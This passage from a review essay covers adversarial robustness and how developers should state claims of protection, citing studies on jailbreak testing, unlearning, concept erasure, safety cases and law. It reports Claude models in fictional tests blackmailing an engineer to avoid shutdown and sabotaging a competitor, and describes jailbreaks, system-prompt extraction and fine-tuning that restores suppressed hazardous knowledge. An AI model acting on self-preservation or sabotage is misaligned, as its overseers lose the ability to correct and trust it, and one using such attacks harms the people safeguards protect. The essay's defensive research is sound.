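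Their results across families were mixed. The same version, trained only on jailbreaks, also made a model less likely to flatter its user. Perhaps a model can correct both problems by ignoring how a request is framed. But three versions that train on internal states failed on conversations in which the user keeps rejecting the model's answers. These versions made the model's responses more distressed and weakened its refusals of harmful requests.

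*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares two families of attack on malware detectors, PGD and MalGuise, which is based on tree search. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training against PGD didn't reliably help against MalGuise, even when the limit on changes was raised. The paper concludes that robustness belongs to "the model-threat pairing" and not to the model alone.

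### Access to an attack program

A developer who can't describe the full set of changes an attacker could make may still have a program that searches that set. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) worked out what guarantees a developer can get from such a program.

Suppose first that the program is perfect. Given a classifier and a labelled example, it either returns a change that fools the classifier or correctly reports that none exists. The developer repeatedly runs the program on the training examples, trains the classifier on each successful attack it finds, and stops after a full pass without one. With enough examples, the final classifier has low error against every attack in the class, including attacks found by programs the developer has never seen.

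The procedure has to stop eventually, so there must be a limit, called the Littlestone dimension, on how many mistakes the classifier can make while learning. If a classifier has to find the right cut-off among a million possible values, each mistake can rule out half of the remaining ones, as in binary search, so about 20 mistakes are enough. Montasser and colleagues prove that a perfect attack program gives a guarantee if and only if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

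For a large neural network, the limit on mistakes may be finite but too high to be useful. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so the halving argument limits it only to 112 billion mistakes. A perfect attack program is also generally infeasible, even for simple classes of change.

With an imperfect program, the developer replaces the classifier each time the program fools it, and stops when one survives enough attacks in a row. In the cut-off example there are at most 21 classifiers to try. If one survives 604 attacks in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that the program would fool that classifier at most 1% of the time. But the guarantee covers only that program, and only if it doesn't learn or change. A stronger program that searches the same class might succeed far more often.

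Developers who train against PGD or GCG are at best in this second position. Montasser and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training had no formal guarantee even against future attacks generated by the same program used in training.

In another setting, the developer keeps learning after release. The attacker may use any method and may know the current classifier, but the developer sees each successful attack afterwards, learns the correct answer and updates the classifier. The total number of successful attacks then never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, which is about 20 in the cut-off example.

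| What the developer has | Attackers covered | Guarantee | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect attack program | Everyone who stays within the class of changes | Low error after release | Such programs are generally infeasible |
| An imperfect attack program | That program, unchanged | Low error after release | Any other attacker may do better |
| A view of every successful attack after release | Everyone who stays within the class of changes, including attackers who adapt | A limited number of successes | The developer must notice each attack and be able to afford it |

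Both the figures in the cut-off example and the guarantee after release assume that some classifier the developer could learn resists every attack. A guarantee that only limits the number of successful attacks may be acceptable for a spam filter, but it would be a poor one for a model that could help someone make a weapon. Montasser and colleagues leave open when training against one attacker guarantees protection against a different one, which is the question most developers would like answered.

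### Training on reasons instead of cases

Safety training has a related problem even without an attacker, because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional tests, the company's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competitor's work. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

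Training on the same kind of dilemma, but with answers in which the model reasoned about its ethical obligations, reduced the rate to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, the rate was about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of problems. Such training can therefore be worse than no training for a developer who relies on the test, because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there.

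In another set of training data, the user faces the ethical dilemma instead of the model, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas for the model itself, and the resulting model also did better in the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, so giving advice was not enough by itself. The quality of the answers may therefore have mattered more than the change of subject, and the researchers say that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

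In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about the values it should have. For one copy, the documents explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. For the other, they explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted both values, so the reasons given in the earlier documents determined which value each copy learned.

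The same method worked on dilemmas like those in the Claude tests. Bad behaviour fell from 68% to 5% for one model with 32 billion parameters, and from 54% to 7% for another. Training only on examples with written-out reasoning reduced it to 48% and 14%. This advantage may depend on having few examples, because the simpler training caught up on the second model when it used up to 80,000 of them.

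Li and colleagues also compared explaining the values behind a short list of rules with adding more detailed rules. Both reduced bad behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a rule to justify a harmful action. In one model, such reinterpretations fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

All these experiments tested the model in situations that differed from training, but nobody designed those situations to defeat the training. The low rates are therefore not evidence of protection against an attacker who searches for dilemmas in which the model still behaves badly.

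## How should a claim of protection be stated?

A developer who doesn't know how far protection extends can still state exactly what the evidence covers. Published guidance is largely consistent about what such a statement should contain, but how powerful an attacker to assume has long been disputed.

### The parts of a claim

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence and say it should set out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim tends to be either impossible to disprove or trivially false. If a company calls its image classifier "robust" and someone fools it by painting over half the picture, the company can reply that it never meant that kind of change. If the company instead claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of length up to 1.5, a single successful attack within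 that limit disproves the claim. A successful ℓ∞ attack that exceeds the ℓ2 limit may show that the defence is of little use, but Carlini and colleagues would not call it a break.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) uses similar categories and adds the stage at which the attacker acts, since tampering with training data calls for different defences than sending prompts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards must prevent, preferably with the threat actors and assumptions. Developers then list the safeguards, collect evidence (partly through outsiders), plan regular retests, and decide whether all this is enough.

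The checklist below combines this guidance. The last column fills it in for Claude Fable 5, using the jailbreak tests by Timm and colleagues.

| Part of the claim | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | The system, its version and the behaviour | Claude Fable 5's refusals in five areas of misuse |
| Attacker's goal | What the attacker wants | A universal jailbreak |
| Access | Prompts, output probabilities, weights or training data | Prompts |
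| Knowledge of the defence | What the attacker knows and uses | No tailoring to this model |
| Budget | Attempts, hours, computation or money | 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 chosen by experts |
| Success measure | What counts as a success, and how often it happened | Works on more than 75% of requests in at least one area; none did |
| Grade of support | Proof, search or sample | Sample |
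| Attackers tried | Families of attack, including important omissions | Combinations of 67 building blocks; no attacks that revise themselves |
| Date | When the test took place and when to repeat it | 2026; no retest date |

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except perhaps a small secret. The secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A hidden system prompt is also a poor secret. NIST cites research in which a few fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

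Reporting average accuracy separately for each attack can also mislead. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half the test images, but on different halves. The average is 50% under either attack, yet an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every image. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for results per image, as in union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. They also ask for accuracy without any attack, since a defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless.

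They warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it was the strongest one known. The developer has tuned the defence to that attack, so another attack may now be stronger. They add that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some of the best defences fail parts of it. If every row is filled in, a reader knows what the developer tested, but the tests may still have been poor.

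### Three overclaims rewritten

"Robust to jailbreaks" often means only that a fixed collection of attacks failed. For Claude Fable 5, the tests in the table would support this instead:

> In 2026 tests, none of 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations of jailbreak techniques worked on more than 75% of requests in any of five areas of misuse. The tests did not include attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

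The longer version also includes the threshold for success, which a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests in all five areas would not have met.

"Knowledge removed" is a poor description of most unlearning. For the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues attacked, the evidence supports a much weaker statement:

> When asked directly, the model answers 29.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 64.4% before unlearning and 25% for guessing. Anyone who can fine-tune it on ten examples about permitted subjects can raise this to 61.6%.

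The word for that is "suppressed". A developer with better evidence could claim more, for example that retraining the model on some of the facts brought back few of the others. The developer would still have to say which attacks nobody had tried.

"Guards against nonlinear adversaries" covers every possible probe, and experimenters can train only a few. For gender in the biographies that Simai and colleagues used, a fair version would be:

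> After erasure, three further kinds of nonlinear probe predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common value. We have not shown that other probes would fail.

For the tweets, the statement would also have to mention the permutation test, which still detected a dependence on race in most of the largest samples. Without it, the claim would be misleading even though every number in it would be correct.

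### Claims that state their own limits

Some researchers already write this way. Simai and colleagues say before their first theorem that training may not reach the ideal conditions the theorem assumes. They also went beyond listing their assumptions and tested how much it matters that the hidden attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. When they gradually broke this independence in a simulation, small violations made erasure only slightly worse.

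*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, October 2026) also limits its claim, but in a less prominent place. Its method separates an unwanted concept from useful information before applying standard erasure methods. Pont and Garth measure usefulness by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of task label and concept value that the classifier handles worst. The method raised this accuracy by about 22 points on average, with linear leakage held below 10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect prediction.

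In an appendix, Pont and Garth also tried a nonlinear probe. On biographies of surgeons and nurses, nonlinear leakage of gender was 98.9 before erasure and still 98.6 after their method followed by LEACE. They correctly conclude that their main results show better task performance at matched *linear* leakage, and do not guarantee complete removal of the concept. But in the abstract they mention only "comparable concept leakage", so someone who reads no further could take the claim to cover all leakage. They should specify "linear" in the sentence that reports the 22 points.

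A claim based on a proof should also state its limits clearly, because a system's operator can sometimes enforce them. For ordinary software, Anthropic's proofs of October 2026 cover every input up to a set size, no matter how an attacker came up with it. They guarantee nothing for longer inputs, but whoever runs the software can reject those before they reach it.

### Unlimited attackers or realistic budgets?

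Researchers disagree about how many resources an attacker should be allowed in a fair test. Nasr and colleagues follow the security tradition, which allows as many as the attack needs. Carlini and colleagues assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues, for example, that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

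This standard prevents a developer from concluding that a defence is strong when it has only been tested against a weak attacker. It also suits attacks that need to be found only once, because someone may spend weeks finding a jailbreak and then publish it for everyone else to use.

The opposing view starts from the attackers a system will actually face. *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research* (2018) said that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. It proposed describing plausible attackers by their motivations, constraints and abilities. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. It still sees value in testing before release, because this can make attacks harder than would-be attackers can manage or are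 willing to attempt.

If that theoretical result applies to real models, an unlimited attacker would beat nearly all of them. The security tradition's test then could not distinguish a model that takes minutes to jailbreak from one that takes hours. That difference can matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a model.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the claim includes a computing budget for the attacker. An attack that takes a month of computation refutes "no attacker can do this" but not "no attacker can do this in a day". The rule that critics must stay within the stated threat model then covers computation as well as the size of an image change. But the developer has to choose the budget before seeing the attack and explain why real attackers would not exceed it. Making an attack take ten seconds instead of one deters nobody, whereas adding a month might deter an amateur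 but not a government.

### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

A safety case is one way to justify such a budget. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument can rest on the model's lack of a dangerous ability, but if the model has that ability, the argument has to rest on safeguards.

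*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer fulfils over time. Adding the time that a real attacker would lose to account bans gives an estimate of how long an attacker needs to get past the safeguards.

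The developer then converts time into risk:

Risk = a × D × average of p(T)

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a success. T is the time an attacker is willing to spend, and p(t) is the probability of success after time t. The average is over attackers, who differ in their patience. Safeguards change p. If an attacker needs extra time E to get past them, then

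p_with safeguards(t + E) = p_without safeguards(t)

so the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later.

The numbers in this example are invented. Fifty people a year make an attempt, and with an unprotected model, anyone who spends at least 30 days has a 10% chance of success. If 40% of the fifty would spend that long, the expected number of successes is 50 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2 per year. If the safeguards add 60 days and only 5% would persist for 90, the expected number falls to 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25. If 0.1 successes a year would have happened without any AI model, the model's contribution is 0.15. The developer multiplies this by D and compares the result with a limit set in advance.

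The developer also has to plan for the safeguards to fail. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E drops to almost nothing and the risk climbs gradually back towards its old level, because attackers still need time for the rest of their project. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, with illustrative settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore stay below it. This reasoning fails for harms that someone could cause within days of getting the jailbreak, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

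The safety case specifies the attacker class mainly in its premise that red-teamers are on average more competent than individual "novice" attackers and have comparable resources and good incentives. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It also assumes that the model can add significant risk only by helping such novices. An experienced team with a large budget is outside this class, so a developer worried about one would need a different safety case.

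The premise is weaker than it looks even for novices, because comparing averages reveals little about the most skilled novice, and a novice can use a jailbreak that an expert found. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. They also keep the red team's prompts out of the safeguards' training, except through the kind of routine repairs that would happen after release. Otherwise the safeguards might work only against those red-teamers.

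They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Its main benefit may be making people write the inputs down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the approach as a way to link test results to release decisions. Someone who disagrees with a decision can then dispute the number of attempts or the patience of attackers, instead of arguing about whether the safeguards are "strong".

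### Why claims should expire

Clymer and colleagues call for testing throughout a model's deployment because a claim based on failed attacks can become false without any change to the model. NIST says that evaluations measure vulnerability at a particular moment and may miss what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do. The UK AI Security Institute lists new ways around safeguards as one of the outside developments that can change what users get from a model.

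Attackers use AI models to write and revise attacks, so better models let them succeed in fewer tries. If an attacker's model succeeds on one try in 1,000 against some defence, the attacker needs about 693 independent tries for an even chance of success. If next year's model succeeds on one try in 100, about 69 tries are enough. The same defence is then no longer safe against a number of tries that it used to withstand.

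Some claims of protection should last longer than others. Claims about the cost of an attack probably expire soonest, since they depend on prices, tools and the attackers' skill. A claim that a list of published attacks failed remains true but becomes less relevant with each new attack. A theorem about every change within a fixed radius holds however good attackers get, and so would a claim that a representation is independent of an attribute, if it were true. Cryptographic claims are in between, because they hold only while the underlying problem stays hard.

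A retest date makes sense for most claims of protection, but some events should end a claim before that date. One is an update to the model or its safeguards, since the tests covered the old version. Others are a new fine-tuning service, a leak of the weights, and a successful attack from a family that the developer had not tried.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers several parts of the checklist. Companies can voluntarily sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to make safety measures robust against pressure such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. When they evaluate those measures, they must consider how people could get around them and how likely the measures' effectiveness is to change. The code is more specific about attackers in its rules on model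 theft, which require signatories to name the threat actors their security is meant to stop.

Companies include these details in their reports to the EU's AI Office. The code requires them to publish summaries only when publication is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, so the public may see a much shorter claim than the regulator does.

In the United States, the main general rule is the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In December 2024, the FTC applied this rule to a claim about attackers in a case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. IntelliVision had said that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video of a face. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this, and the settlement required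 it to support such claims with competent and reliable testing.

The American rule makes a broad claim legally riskier than a narrow one, because a company that promises protection against every photo and video needs evidence about more than the few it tested. The rule doesn't require the company to publish its threat model.
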